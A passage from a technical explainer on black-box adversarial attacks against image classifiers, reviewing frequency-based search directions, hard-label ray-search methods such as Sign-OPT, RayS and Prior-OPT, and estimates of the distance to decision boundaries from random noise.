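For ℓ1, the formula predicts no dependence on m, because 1/q is 0. On MNIST the curves converged when the attack could change at least about 10% of the coordinates, but not for smaller subspaces. The smallest ℓ1 perturbation changes only the most heavily weighted coordinate, which a small random set usually lacks. Godfrey and colleagues estimated this effect by comparing the largest of m normally distributed weights with the largest of d, which gives a factor of 1.7 for m = 31 and d = 3,072. This corrected the curves for the smallest subspaces but overcorrected those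 for intermediate ones. On the two larger datasets, success sometimes fell as the ℓ1 budget rose, which they took as a sign that the attack might not be working properly.

All their success rates include images that the network misclassified without any perturbation. These made up about 27% of the ImageNet images, so an attack that changed no predictions would still have a success rate of about 27%.

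### Frequency directions

A random subspace of m dimensions out of d captures a share m/d of the normal's squared length. If a subspace captures a share s, the distance to the boundary within it is R/√s. For a subspace of 31 dimensions out of 3,072, this distance is 10R if the subspace is random, but 2R if it captures a quarter of the squared length. Finding a subspace that captures that much requires some knowledge of the classifier or its training data.

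Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so most of the image's variation is in smooth, large-scale patterns. This suggests using waves as search directions. A Fourier direction is a striped pattern with a fixed number of cycles down and across the image. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) uses products of two cosines. For an N × N image, the value of pattern (i, j) at row a and column b is proportional to

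cos(πi(2a + 1)/2N) · cos(πj(2b + 1)/2N).

Pattern (0, 0) changes the brightness uniformly, and larger i and j give a finer checkered pattern. The N² patterns are mutually perpendicular and together can reproduce any image, so searching along all of them is equivalent to searching along the coordinate axes after a rotation.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, added one Fourier pattern at a time to test images, with a random sign, and recorded the error rate. They kept the Euclidean norm at 4 for CIFAR-10 and 15.7 for ImageNet, so they measured error at a fixed distance rather than the distance at which each ray first crossed the boundary. If the norm applies to each colour channel separately, as the definition suggests, 15.7 is an RMS change of about 18 brightness levels. Ordinarily trained networks were highly sensitive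 to every frequency they tested except the lowest. Some patterns reduced ImageNet accuracy to below 30%, and at norm 24 to below 10%, although people could still recognise the images. The same direction works on most images, so an attacker needs no information about the individual image.

Adding Gaussian noise to the training images, or training on adversarial examples, made the CIFAR-10 network much more robust to high-frequency perturbations but less robust to those at the lowest frequencies. When Yin and colleagues added random noise restricted to the lowest frequencies, the ordinarily trained network made less than half as many errors as the networks trained with Gaussian noise or adversarial examples.

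In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) measured the distance to the decision boundary within subspaces, each spanned by a small group of DCT patterns, from low to high frequency. They searched for the closest boundary point in each subspace using DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the boundary as flat and moves to the nearest point on it. For a LeNet on MNIST and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the boundary was close at low frequencies and far away at high ones. For a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, the distances were more even across the spectrum.

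On ImageNet, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found a distant boundary at high frequencies, most of which are outside the range that Yin and colleagues mapped. Yin and colleagues found sensitivity at nearly all frequencies, which seems to contradict this result, but their ImageNet map covers only the 63 × 63 lowest frequencies. These go up to 31 cycles across the image, whereas an image 224 pixels wide can hold 112.

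To find out whether the pattern came from the data or from the network architecture, they swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet the distances largely swapped as well, so the data must play a large part. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, 2023) found that the frequencies to which a network is sensitive also depend on its architecture and training method. The paper computes these sensitivities by applying the Fourier transform to the network's gradient, which gives the gradient's components along all the Fourier directions at once, without a search along each wave.

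### Building a direction from basis vectors

SimBA, the attack in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), uses a basis of this kind without gradients. It needs the classifier's output probabilities, so hard-label access is not enough.

1. Pick a random basis vector q that the attack has not used yet.
2. Add εq to the image. If the probability of the correct class falls, keep the change.
3. Otherwise, try −εq and keep that change if the probability falls.
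4. Repeat until the label changes.

The basis vectors are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared Euclidean norm of the perturbation is at most Tε² after T steps of size ε. For example, a hundred steps of size 0.2 move the image a Euclidean distance of at most 2. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) notes the Tε² bound in its summary of the attack.

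SimBA takes equal steps along all the vectors it uses, while the best direction in their subspace would weight them unequally. For a flat boundary and a random basis, equal steps reduce the alignment by only about 20% on average, from √(T/d) for the best combination to 0.80√(T/d). If R = 0.1, d = 3,072 and ε = 0.2, the attack takes about 35 steps and ends at a distance of 12R. It needs roughly 50 queries, because the first sign it tries works half the time. This assumes that the probability falls whenever the image moves towards the boundary.

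A better basis reduces both the distance and the number of queries. The 8 × 8 lowest-frequency cosine patterns in each of three colour channels give 192 directions. If these captured half of the normal's squared length, the same attack would need about 12 steps and end at a distance of 7R.

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* compared individual pixels with low-frequency DCT patterns as search directions. Either adding or subtracting the pattern lowered the probability of the correct class for 98% of the DCT directions but only 73% of the pixel directions, and the decrease tended to be steeper for DCT. If the probability changed linearly along every direction, both figures would be 100%, because one of the two signs would always lower it. Where neither sign did, the slope must have been too small relative to the curvature over the length of the step.

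The attack works with any perpendicular basis, but the paper tested only these two because they are easy to generate. A complete random basis for a 224 × 224 colour image would contain about 23 billion numbers, while each cosine pattern comes from a short formula.

### Directions from the curvature of the boundary

In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) derived their directions from the network's decision boundaries. For a target class such as "frog", they moved each image of another class to the nearest boundary with "frog" and measured how the boundary curved there in every direction. They averaged these measurements over the images and extracted a set of perpendicular directions, ordered by curvature.

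A boundary that wraps around x, like the ball of radius 50R, can be close even in directions perpendicular to n. If the radius is 5R, a perpendicular ray and its opposite both cross the boundary at a distance of 3R from x, so the attacker doesn't need to know the sign. Jetley and colleagues found that moving images either way along the most positively curved directions increasingly caused them to be classified as the target class. Moving along the most negatively curved directions caused images of the target class to be classified as something else, while moving along the flattest had almost no effect over a wide range. The same directions worked for most images.

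Jetley and colleagues then projected the images onto a few of these directions and measured how accurately the networks classified the results. In many cases, relatively few of the most curved directions were enough to recover most of the accuracy, whereas the flattest directions contributed little. Perturbations from three existing attacks also lay mainly in the most curved directions. When they restricted DeepFool to different subspaces, it found small perturbations only in those that the network also used for classification. They concluded that a defence can't remove the vulnerable directions without losing accuracy.

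They also found a simpler way to get such a basis, without measuring curvature. They computed DeepFool perturbations for many images and applied singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the perpendicular directions that account for most of a set of vectors. The resulting directions gave similar classification results.

One of their experiments lets us estimate the share s for low frequencies. They shrank 2,000 ImageNet images from 227 pixels a side and enlarged them again, which removes fine detail. They did the same to DeepFool perturbations for AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, and reported the average norms before and after. Squaring the ratios of these norms gives the approximate shares in the table. The last two columns are R/√s for the perturbations and for a random subspace of the same dimension.

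| Reduced side | Share of dimensions | Share of image kept | Share of perturbation kept | Distance, low frequencies | Distance, random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 78% | 98% | 69% | 1.20R | 1.14R |
| 150 | 44% | 97% | 54% | 1.36R | 1.51R |
| 120 | 28% | 95% | 43% | 1.53R | 1.89R |
| 100 | 19% | 94% | 35% | 1.68R | 2.27R |

At 100 pixels, low frequencies capture nearly twice as much of the perturbation as a random subspace would. The advantage is modest because the perturbations are far less concentrated at low frequencies than the images are. At 200 pixels, a random subspace would capture slightly more of the perturbation than low frequencies do.

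The experiment also tested shrinking the images as a defence. At 100 pixels, AlexNet's accuracy fell from 57.75% to 48.10%, and the original perturbations changed 41.65% of the predictions, down from all of them. Some of those changes probably came from the shrinking itself. Making the perturbations ten times larger raised the share of changed predictions to 88.30%, although the perturbations were still very small compared with the images.

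### When the basis doesn't match

A basis that suits one network can be no better than a random one for another. Yin and colleagues found that PGD perturbations of an ordinarily trained network were spread evenly over the frequencies, so a low-frequency subspace would capture about the same share of them as a random one. After adversarial training, the perturbations were concentrated at low frequencies, so the same subspace would work much better.

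The training data can also change which directions yield adversarial examples. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the high frequencies from CIFAR-10 images, keeping only the lowest 16 × 16 of the 32 × 32 cosine patterns. A network trained on these images became largely insensitive to high frequencies. So did a network trained on the original images and then fine-tuned on the filtered ones for a few epochs. High-frequency directions that had reached its decision boundary at a short distance no longer did.

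An attacker can instead take the basis from a network whose weights are known. According to *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models* (2020), this can be more efficient than using DCT patterns, but only if the known network is similar enough to the target.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured how much a poor choice of subspace increases the distance to a network's decision boundary. They used artificial data with 100 dimensions, where the two classes differed in only one direction and everything else was noise. A network with ten hidden layers classified the test data perfectly. The median distance to its boundary was 2.5 along the informative direction, 27.9 within a random three-dimensional subspace, and 102 within a three-dimensional subspace perpendicular to the informative direction. The √(d/m) law predicts about 14 for the random subspace. The difference could be chance, since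 they drew only one random subspace. For a flat boundary, about 15% of random subspaces would give a distance at least as large.

Random bases reveal little about which features a network uses, because every random subspace of a given size captures roughly the same share of the normal to the decision boundary, so the distances to the boundary are all similar. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues replaced the cosine patterns with a random basis on real images, the differences between directions disappeared.

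## Optimising the direction

Most of the searches described so far choose their rays without using the distances already measured. A search can instead compare the distances along neighbouring rays and turn towards the shorter ones. Random rays practically never cross a flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions within 2R, but such a search can find a ray that does with fewer than a thousand measurements of how g changes with direction.

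### From labels to slopes

Unlike the label, the distance g(θ) gives a search a slope to follow. For the line 3z₁ + 4z₂ = 0 and x = (1, 0.5), the ray that only decreases z₁ crosses the line at a distance of 1.667. Turning the ray by 1° towards the closest boundary point reduces this distance to 1.629. Finding the closest adversarial example therefore means minimising the real-valued function g over directions.

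For a flat boundary we can write down the gradient of this function. Let θ have length 1 and alignment a = n·θ with the closest direction n. Then

∇g(θ) = −(R/a²)(n − aθ).

The vector n − aθ is the part of n perpendicular to θ, so a gradient descent step turns the ray towards n. A step of size 1/g(θ) gives the direction n/a, which points at the closest boundary point. In the example, θ = (−1, 0), the gradient is (0, 2.22) and the step size is 0.6. The new direction is (−1, −1.33), which is parallel to n = (−0.6, −0.8).

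One exact gradient would thus solve the problem, but it has d components, and a search with hard-label access can only measure the slope of g along one chosen direction at a time. Suppose the search measures q slopes along random directions, combines them and takes the best step. On average, this step recovers a fraction q/d of the part of n that θ still lacks. If the search starts from a ray nearly perpendicular to n, 1 − a² is about e^(−K/d) after it has measured K slopes in total.

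| Distance reached | Slopes needed | d = 3,072 | d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2R | 0.29d | 880 | 43,000 |
| 1.41R | 0.69d | 2,100 | 104,000 |
| 1.1R | 1.75d | 5,400 | 264,000 |

The work required grows in proportion to d instead of exponentially. This doesn't contradict the exponential lower bound that Nelson and colleagues proved for Euclidean distance, because their worst case is a ball with one slice cut off. For that shape, g is the same in nearly every direction, so its slope is nearly always zero and can't guide a descent.

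### Estimating slopes from distances

Cheng and colleagues estimate the gradient by finite differences. They draw a vector u with normally distributed entries, measure g at θ and at θ + βu with β = 0.005, and compute

(g(θ + βu) − g(θ))/β · u.

The fraction is the slope of g along u. Because a single estimate is very noisy in high dimensions, they average 20 of them and subtract a multiple of the average from θ. A line search chooses the multiple by trying several step sizes. (Taken literally, u has a length of about √d, so for a large photograph βu would be almost twice as long as a unit vector θ. The calculations here assume that u has length 1.)

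Even a gradient estimate averaged from 20 exact slopes has an alignment of only about √(20/d) with the true gradient, or 0.08 for d = 3,072. The descent still works because the small correct parts add up over many steps, while the errors point in a different direction at each step.

The slopes are also small. If R = 0.1 and the ray already has an alignment of 0.5, a typical slope in 3,072 dimensions is 0.006, so moving θ by 0.005 changes g by only 0.00003. Measuring this change requires locating both crossings to within about a millionth, which takes roughly a dozen queries per slope even when the search starts from the previous distance.

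The convergence theorem in the same paper assumes that the gradient of g is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it changes by at most a constant times the change in θ. The method then needs on the order of d/δ² iterations to bring the average squared length of the gradient down to δ². Halving δ therefore takes four times as many iterations, and crossings must be located eight times more precisely, which adds three bisection queries to each distance measurement. If g is Lipschitz continuous but its gradient is not, the bound rises to the order of d²/δ³. In both cases, the theorem guarantees only that the method reaches a point where g is nearly flat, and g may be lower elsewhere.

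Cheng and colleagues tested the method on 100 images per dataset and compared it with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which has full access to the network and uses its gradients.

| Dataset | Ray search, mean ℓ2 distance | Queries | Carlini–Wagner | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.011 | 126,486 | 0.992 | 1.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.145 | 133,662 | 0.101 | 1.43 |
| ImageNet | 3.11 | 237,342 | 1.94 | 1.61 |

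In the ImageNet search, the mean distance fell from 6.98 after 71,100 queries to 4.71 after 127,086, and it was still falling. Boundary Attack, an earlier method that takes a random walk along the decision boundary, reached 3.77 after 260,797 queries. An evaluator who had only the ray search would have overestimated the ImageNet network's robustness by at least 60%, since the Carlini–Wagner distance is itself an upper bound on R.

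At a dozen queries per distance, the ImageNet budget allows about 20,000 distance measurements. On a flat boundary, the best of 20,000 random rays typically crosses at 97R, while a descent from a random start would reach 2.8R after measuring 20,000 slopes. The measured ratio of 1.61 is lower still. The first ray pointed towards an image of another class, so it was probably better aligned than a random ray, and the true R may be well below 1.94.

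Cheng and colleagues attacked an ensemble of decision trees that classified 98.09% of MNIST test images correctly, close to the convolutional network's 99.5%. But after about 32,000 queries, the mean distance from an image to its adversarial example was only 0.55.

### Comparing two rays with one query

Descent requires knowing which neighbouring rays are shorter, but not necessarily by how much. *Sign-OPT* uses this to avoid most of the bisection. It turns the ray slightly towards a random direction u and queries the new ray at the old distance g(θ). If the label there is wrong, the new ray is at most as long as the old one, and u gets the coefficient −1; otherwise u gets +1. The sum of the random directions, weighted by these coefficients, replaces the gradient estimate. Liu and colleagues give 200 as the usual number of directions per step.

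A wrong label at that distance proves that the new ray has already crossed the boundary. If the label is correct, the crossing usually lies further out, although the ray may already have passed through a misclassified region and returned to the correct one.

Ma and colleagues calculated how much accuracy is lost by using only the signs of the slopes. For q mutually perpendicular random directions, the expected alignment between the estimate and the true gradient is close to 0.80√(q/d), compared with about √(q/d) for exact slopes. By this formula, the loss is only 20% for the same number of directions, although they describe it as significant, and the saving in queries far outweighs it. With d = 3,072, 200 queries give 200 signs and an alignment of 0.20. At a dozen queries per slope, the same number gives about 17 exact slopes and an alignment of 0.07.

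However, the old distance must be very precise. If bisection overshoots the boundary by 0.0005 when neighbouring distances differ by 0.00003, almost every new ray will appear shorter. The search must therefore locate the crossing precisely once per step, which is much less work than doing so 200 times.

### Flipping blocks of signs

*RayS*, the method of Chen and Gu, does without a gradient estimate. It considers only sign directions, which suit the ℓ∞ norm, and improves one of them by trial and error:

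1. Start with the direction that increases every coordinate.
2. Divide the coordinates into blocks and reverse the signs in one block.
3. Query the new ray at the shortest distance found so far. If the label is still correct, discard the change after this single query.
4. If the label is wrong, bisect between 0 and that distance and keep the new direction if it is shorter.
5. After trying every block, halve the block size and repeat.

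For example, an input might have eight coordinates with weights (4, 3, −1, 2, −3, −2, 1, −2), and its label might change when the weighted sum has risen by 2. Increasing every coordinate by c raises the sum by 2c, so the label first changes at an ℓ∞ distance of 1.

| Stage | Helpful flips | Rise in the sum per unit | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 2 | 1.000 |
| Blocks of four | coordinates 5–8 | 14 | 0.143 |
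| Blocks of two | none | 14 | 0.143 |
| Single coordinates | 3 and 7 | 18 | 0.111 |

This gives the smallest possible ℓ∞ distance. Blocks of two don't help here because coordinates 3 and 7 each share a block with a coordinate whose sign is already right and whose weight is larger. Liu and colleagues call this "gain cancellation". Large blocks work well when neighbouring pixels affect the score in the same way, as they often do in photographs.

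Chen and Gu tested attacks on an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 for ImageNet, counting an attack as successful if it changed no value by more than 0.05. Within 10,000 queries, RayS succeeded on 99.8% of 1,000 images (with a median of 296 queries), Sign-OPT on 36.0% and the original finite-difference method on 14.2%. These query counts aren't comparable with the 237,000 above, because changing every value by 0.05 moves a 224 × 224 image a Euclidean distance of 19.4, over six times the 3.11 that Cheng and colleagues reached.

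Liu and colleagues argue that this kind of sign flipping gradually recovers the signs of the loss gradient, which an attacker with full access could compute directly. They cite earlier findings that getting the signs right for the largest 20–30% of gradient entries is enough to fool a network on over 70% of images, so the search needn't recover every sign. This is plausible if the boundary is flat. If its weights are normally distributed, the largest quarter account for 52% of their total absolute value. A ray with those signs right and the rest random then crosses the boundary at about twice the smallest possible ℓ∞ distance.

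*Random Directional Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2019) uses hill climbing over random directions. The attack fixes a perturbation size ε and queries the image x + ε·sign(v), where v starts as the gradient of either the network or a substitute. Each iteration picks ten coordinates of v at random, rotates them in pairs, and keeps the first rotation that lowers the probability of the correct class.

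Only the signs of v are used to change the image, so a rotation has an effect only if it flips some of those ten signs. The method is therefore close to RayS with small random blocks, but it needs the class probabilities and returns success or failure at one perturbation size instead of a distance. If no rotation lowers the probability, it stops without an adversarial example. RayS can continue with labels alone because each success gives it a shorter distance to improve on.

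On a ten-class subset of ImageNet with ε = 0.03, hill climbing from a substitute's gradient fooled the network on 73.2% of images, while a single step along the signs of that gradient fooled it on 9.4%. Hill climbing has the advantage of querying the target network many times, whereas the single step never queries it. Luo and colleagues also looked at images on which a single step along the signs of the network's own gradient had failed. At the same ε, the direction that eventually worked was on average 31° to 68° from the gradient, depending on the dataset.

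### Priors from other networks

An evaluator often has other networks trained on the same task and can compute their gradients without querying the target. Ma and colleagues find the point where the current ray crosses such a network's boundary. They compute the gradient there of the network's score margin, the correct label's score minus the highest other score. They prove that this gradient is parallel to the gradient of that network's own g, and use it as a prior, a guess at the gradient of the target's g.

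The simpler of their two methods gives the prior a coefficient of +1 or −1, as it does each random direction, so even a good prior counts no more than a random direction. The other method, Prior-OPT, combines the random directions into a single vector using signs, then measures the slope of g along that vector and along each prior, and uses these slopes to weight them. This requires bisection for only a few rays per step. The table gives the expected alignment with the true gradient, calculated from their formulas for d = 3,072 and 200 directions, one of which is a prior.

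| Alignment of the prior | No prior | Prior with a sign only | Prior-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| 1 | – | 0.07 | 1.00 |

Ma and colleagues tested their methods on 1,000 ImageNet images. The next table shows the mean Euclidean distances after 10,000 queries, where any wrong label counted as a success. Swin and GC ViT are vision transformers, and ResNet-101 is a convolutional network.

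| Target network | *Sign-OPT* | Prior-OPT, 1 prior | 2 priors | 5 priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 4.75 | 2.16 | 1.98 | 1.61 |
| Swin | 9.90 | 9.63 | 4.90 | 2.58 |
| GC ViT | 7.19 | 5.95 | 3.75 | 2.16 |

The choice of networks matters at least as much as their number. On another transformer, ViT, a prior from the convolutional ResNet-50 alone gave a mean distance of 5.20, worse than the 4.57 *Sign-OPT* achieved without a prior. Adding a prior from ConViT, which is partly a transformer, reduced the distance to 3.61.

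### Momentum and starting directions

Xu and colleagues' method, ARS-OPT, keeps the sign-based estimate but adds a second vector m that accumulates past steps. It estimates the gradient ahead of the current direction θ, at a point between θ and m, and uses the result to update both vectors.

For d = 3,072 and 200 directions, projecting the gradient onto a sign-based estimate retains on average only about 4% of it. The method updates θ with this projection, but multiplies it by 24 before updating m, so that m follows the true gradient on average. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues found that their approach, which can also include priors, was more query-efficient than 13 earlier attacks.

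They also prove that after T iterations the gap between g and its minimum is at most proportional to 1/T². Bounds of this kind normally require a convex function, one whose value at the midpoint of two points is at most the average of its values at those points. But g can't be convex unless it is constant, because it depends only on the direction of θ. Suppose g is 1 along θ₁ and 3 along θ₂. The midpoint of θ₁ and 1,000θ₂ points almost exactly along θ₂, so g is close to 3 there, although convexity would allow at most 2. The rate is therefore better evidence of how an idealised descent behaves than of how close a search has come to R.

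Liu and colleagues improve the first direction instead. RayS starts by brightening the whole image evenly, which changes only its lowest frequency, but Yin and colleagues had found that ordinary networks are least sensitive to the lowest frequencies. Without using any queries, Liu and colleagues divide the image into blocks, compute the cosine frequencies in each, and draw a random pattern whose mix of frequencies depends on that image. They prove that, under their assumptions, this pattern has a higher cosine similarity to the signs of the loss gradient than a random start. When their search flips signs, it keeps coherent regions of the pattern together to reduce the cancellation that fixed blocks cause.

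### Where the distance jumps

All the methods that estimate slopes rely on g changing gradually. Cheng and colleagues plotted g for three classifiers in the plane and found it continuous each time. But if the wrong region is a disc, g jumps to infinity when the ray turns past its edge, and a protrusion can make g jump between two finite distances. For example, suppose x is the origin and the label is wrong wherever z₁ is at least 3, and also in a narrow finger that reaches back towards x along the z₁ axis. The finger is 0.4 wide and has a rounded end at distance 1 from x.

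A ray at a small angle to the axis hits the finger. At 9.6° it grazes the rounded end, at a distance of 1.18. Just beyond that angle, it misses the finger and hits the flat boundary at a distance of 3.04. The table compares g with the distances found by a search that turns gradually from 20° towards the axis and starts at each angle from the distance found at the previous one, as Cheng and colleagues do.

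| Angle | g | Distance the search returns |
|---|---|---|
| 20° | 3.19 | 3.19 |
| 9.7° | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| 9.5° | 1.16 | 3.04 |
| 5° | 1.02 | 3.01 |
| 3.7° | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Between 9.6° and 3.8°, the ray enters the finger, leaves it and then reaches the flat boundary. The search finds the correct label just before the flat boundary and stops there. Below 3.8°, the ray stays inside the finger, so the search steps back by 1% about 110 times until it reaches the near end. The distance returned by the search therefore jumps at 3.8°, which is not the angle at which g jumps.

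g jumps at the grazing ray even though the finger's outline has no corner there, so a smooth boundary isn't enough to make g continuous. In their proof that g has a gradient, Ma and colleagues also require the score margin to be falling along the ray at a non-zero rate when it reaches zero. At a grazing point the rate is zero. They call the condition weak and say that it generally holds unless someone constructs a function to violate it. In the example, it fails for only two of the rays that cross the boundary, one on each side of the finger. But a search that turns across either ray still has to get past the jump in g.

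Even before the jump, the slope of g grows without limit as the ray approaches the grazing angle. It is 0.6 per radian at 5° and 8 per radian at 9.5°. Neither version of the convergence theorem covers this case, since both require g to be at least Lipschitz continuous.

A finite difference across the jump divides a change of almost 2 by 0.005, which gives a slope of nearly 400, so that direction dominates the average. Ma and colleagues limit the length of their gradient estimates because finite differences can make them very large. In *Sign-OPT*, a direction contributes the same amount however large the jump is, and RayS does not assume continuity.

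### Local minima

In the finger example, descent along the flat boundary happens to lead to the finger. If the same finger pointed at x from 45° to the side, a search starting at 20° would turn towards 0° and stop there, at a distance of 3, because the boundary is farther away in every neighbouring direction. The search would miss the adversarial example at distance 1.

g can have separate local minima without a jump between them. For example, if the label is wrong where z₁ ≥ 1 and where z₁ ≤ −0.4, a descent that starts on the positive side ends at a distance of 1, and one that starts on the negative side ends at 0.4. Rays parallel to both boundaries, where g is infinite, separate the two sides, so small downhill steps never cross from one to the other. Ma and colleagues start from the shortest of 100 random rays, which here would almost certainly be on the nearer side. In high dimensions,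 though, this doesn't stop the search from missing a close region that random rays almost never hit.

Chen and Gu prove that, given enough queries, the version of RayS that flips one coordinate at a time ends at a direction that no single flip can improve. On a flat boundary, that direction is the best one, because the contributions of the coordinates add up. On a curved boundary, two flips may help only in combination. Suppose there are four coordinates, and that flipping the first and third together shortens the ray while every other change lengthens it. Then no single flip helps, and no block in the hierarchical version contains exactly those two coordinates.

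A search can end at a large distance because it reached a poor local minimum or because it had too few queries. Lack of queries seems to have been the larger problem in the experiments by Ma and colleagues. On Swin, the mean distance for Sign-OPT was 12.4 after 8,000 queries and 9.9 after 10,000, so it was still falling quickly. On ViT, they compared two starts for Prior-OPT with a ResNet-50 prior. Starting from an adversarial example for ResNet-50 instead of the best random ray reduced the mean distance after 1,000 queries from 42.8 to 29.1, but the means after 10,000 queries were 5.0 and 5.2, so the better start mainly saved queries. Because these are averages, individual images could still have ended in different minima.

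The starting direction matters more when the search must reach a particular label k. Most rays may never enter that label's region, so g_k is infinite for them and comparing two such rays gives no slope. The search therefore usually starts in the direction of an image that already has label k. Its progress then depends on that image, so Ma and colleagues gave every method the same image for each target class.

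Priors are also harder to use when the search targets a particular label, because the ray may reach label k in the target network but not in the other one. When this happens, Ma and colleagues substitute a label that the ray does reach in the other network. On ViT, with priors from ResNet-50 and ConViT, Prior-OPT had a mean distance of 12.7 after 20,000 queries, while Sign-OPT reached 8.3 without priors. The simpler method, which gives each prior only a sign, reached 7.5. The substituted labels may partly explain Prior-OPT's larger distance, since they can pull the search towards the wrong region.

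## What a set of rays fails to detect

Suppose a classifier correctly labels every input around a small colour image x, with d = 3,072 values, except those in one ball of radius 50R. The ball's surface comes within R of x, so its centre is 51R away. If R = 0.1, an RMS change of half a brightness level per value is enough to enter the ball. But a ray from x meets the ball only if its alignment with the direction of the centre is at least 0.197 (see the section on random directions), and fewer than one random ray in 5 × 10²⁷ is that well aligned. At a million rays per second, the first hit would take more than 10¹⁴ years on average.

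A search with a thousand random rays would almost certainly find no crossing, and an evaluator could then conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of all directions lead to a wrong label. That conclusion is correct here, but it puts no limit on R, because shrinking the whole arrangement a hundredfold would reduce R from 0.1 to 0.001 without changing the share of directions that hit the ball.

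### Missing the region, hitting it too far away, stepping over it

A search can fail because none of its rays meets the misclassified region, as in this example. Trying more random rays hardly helps. Descent hardly helps either, because g has no slope where it is infinite, and if there is another, more distant boundary, descent can end in a local minimum there. An attack that uses the network's scores may do better. The correct label's score can start to fall far outside the ball, so its gradient at x may reveal the direction of a region that no ray has met.

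A ray can also enter the region far from the point closest to the input. Rays that only graze the ball touch it at √101·R, or about 10R. Alignments above 0.197 become rare so quickly that most random rays that hit the ball nearly graze it. Half of the rays that hit have an alignment below 0.198 and enter the ball beyond 9.0R, so a random hit typically overestimates R ninefold. Optimising the direction corrects this, because turning the ray towards the centre smoothly reduces the distance to the ball until it reaches R.

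A search can also step over a region that its ray passes through. The median ray among those that hit the ball is inside it from 9.0R to 11.2R. With R = 0.1, this interval is 0.21 long, so a scan at spacing 0.5 misses it more than half the time. A finer scan would find the interval but would not help with rays that miss the ball. The search returns an infinite distance whether the scan steps over the ball or the ray misses it. For a ReLU network with known weights, the exact calculation along a line can distinguish the two cases.

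### Random noise at several times the attack's size

*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* gives a simple bound on the probability that random noise reveals a nearby flat boundary. If the noise is drawn uniformly from a ball of radius δ around x, with δ at least R, the label changes with probability at most

½ · (1 − R²/δ²)^(d/2).

The part of the ball beyond the boundary fits inside half of a smaller ball of radius √(δ² − R²). Dividing the volume of this half-ball by that of the original ball gives the bound, which is 10⁻⁷ for d = 3,072 and δ = 10R. The probability that any of 2,000 samples lands beyond the boundary is then at most 0.02%.

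The paper tests this on trained networks. For CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (28 × 28 greyscale images of clothing) and a set of German traffic signs, it trains a separate network to distinguish each pair of classes. For ImageNet, it uses two existing networks with 1,000 classes. The attack searches along a single direction, the loss gradient at x. It tries 256 evenly spaced distances up to 5 and keeps the shortest one that changes the label. The paper then applies 2,000 random perturbations at several multiples of the attack's size to each image on which the attack succeeded.

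The table shows the percentage of test images for which at least one of these perturbations changed the label. For the first three datasets, the figures are medians over pairs of classes. The last column shows the percentage expected for a flat boundary if the attack had found R exactly.

| Dataset | d | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times | Flat boundary, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% | 0.003% |
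| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% | 99% |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% | 0.02% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 150,528 | – | – | 2.5% | 0% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 150,528 | – | – | 1.4% | 0% |

At twice the attack's size, random noise found almost no adversarial examples, as the theorem predicts. At ten times the size, it succeeded on CIFAR-10 thousands of times more often than the last column allows. The attack probably overestimated R, since it tried only one direction per image. On a flat boundary, there is a 41% chance that at least one of 2,000 random perturbations of size 16R succeeds. If the attack stopped at 1.6R, noise ten times as large would reach 16R, which would explain the result. A boundary that curves around the images would also make random noise succeed more often.

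The Fashion-MNIST results deviate in the opposite direction. In 784 dimensions, alignments of 0.1 or more are common enough that about five of the 2,000 perturbations should cross a flat boundary at 10R. If the attack overestimated R, even more should cross. Yet 43% of the images kept their label under all 2,000. The boundary near these images probably bends away from them or encloses a limited region, like the ball.

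The paper also argues that random noise can miss adversarial examples only if there is a gap between the classes. Suppose the data fill two half-balls of radius 1, one for each class, with their flat faces parallel and the decision boundary halfway between them. In high dimensions, almost every point of a half-ball is within a few multiples of 1/√d of its flat face. Random noise of length 1 moves a point by about 1/√d towards or away from the boundary. If the two faces touch, these distances are comparable, and a quarter of the perturbations change the label however large d is. If the faces are 0.2 apart, every point is at least 0.1 from the boundary, and the probability that a perturbation changes the label falls below 5 × 10⁻⁸ for d = 3,072. Noise of a fixed length therefore keeps crossing the boundary as d grows only if R shrinks as fast as 1/√d.

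### Estimating R from samples

Noise can provide information about the boundary even when it changes few labels. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, consider Gaussian noise that changes each coordinate with standard deviation σ. If the boundary is flat, only the component of the noise towards it matters, and this component also has standard deviation σ, whatever the dimension. The label changes when the component exceeds R, so the error rate μ under noise determines R:

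μ = Φ(−R/σ), and therefore R = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ(s) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below s.

An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 implies that the boundary is at a distance R of 0.23 from x. In 3,072 dimensions, the noisy images are about 5.54 from x, more than 20 times as far. A thousand noisy copies would contain about ten errors, give or take three, which puts R between 0.22 and 0.25. The shortest crossing among a thousand random rays would be at about 17R, or roughly 4, which would show only that R is at most 4.

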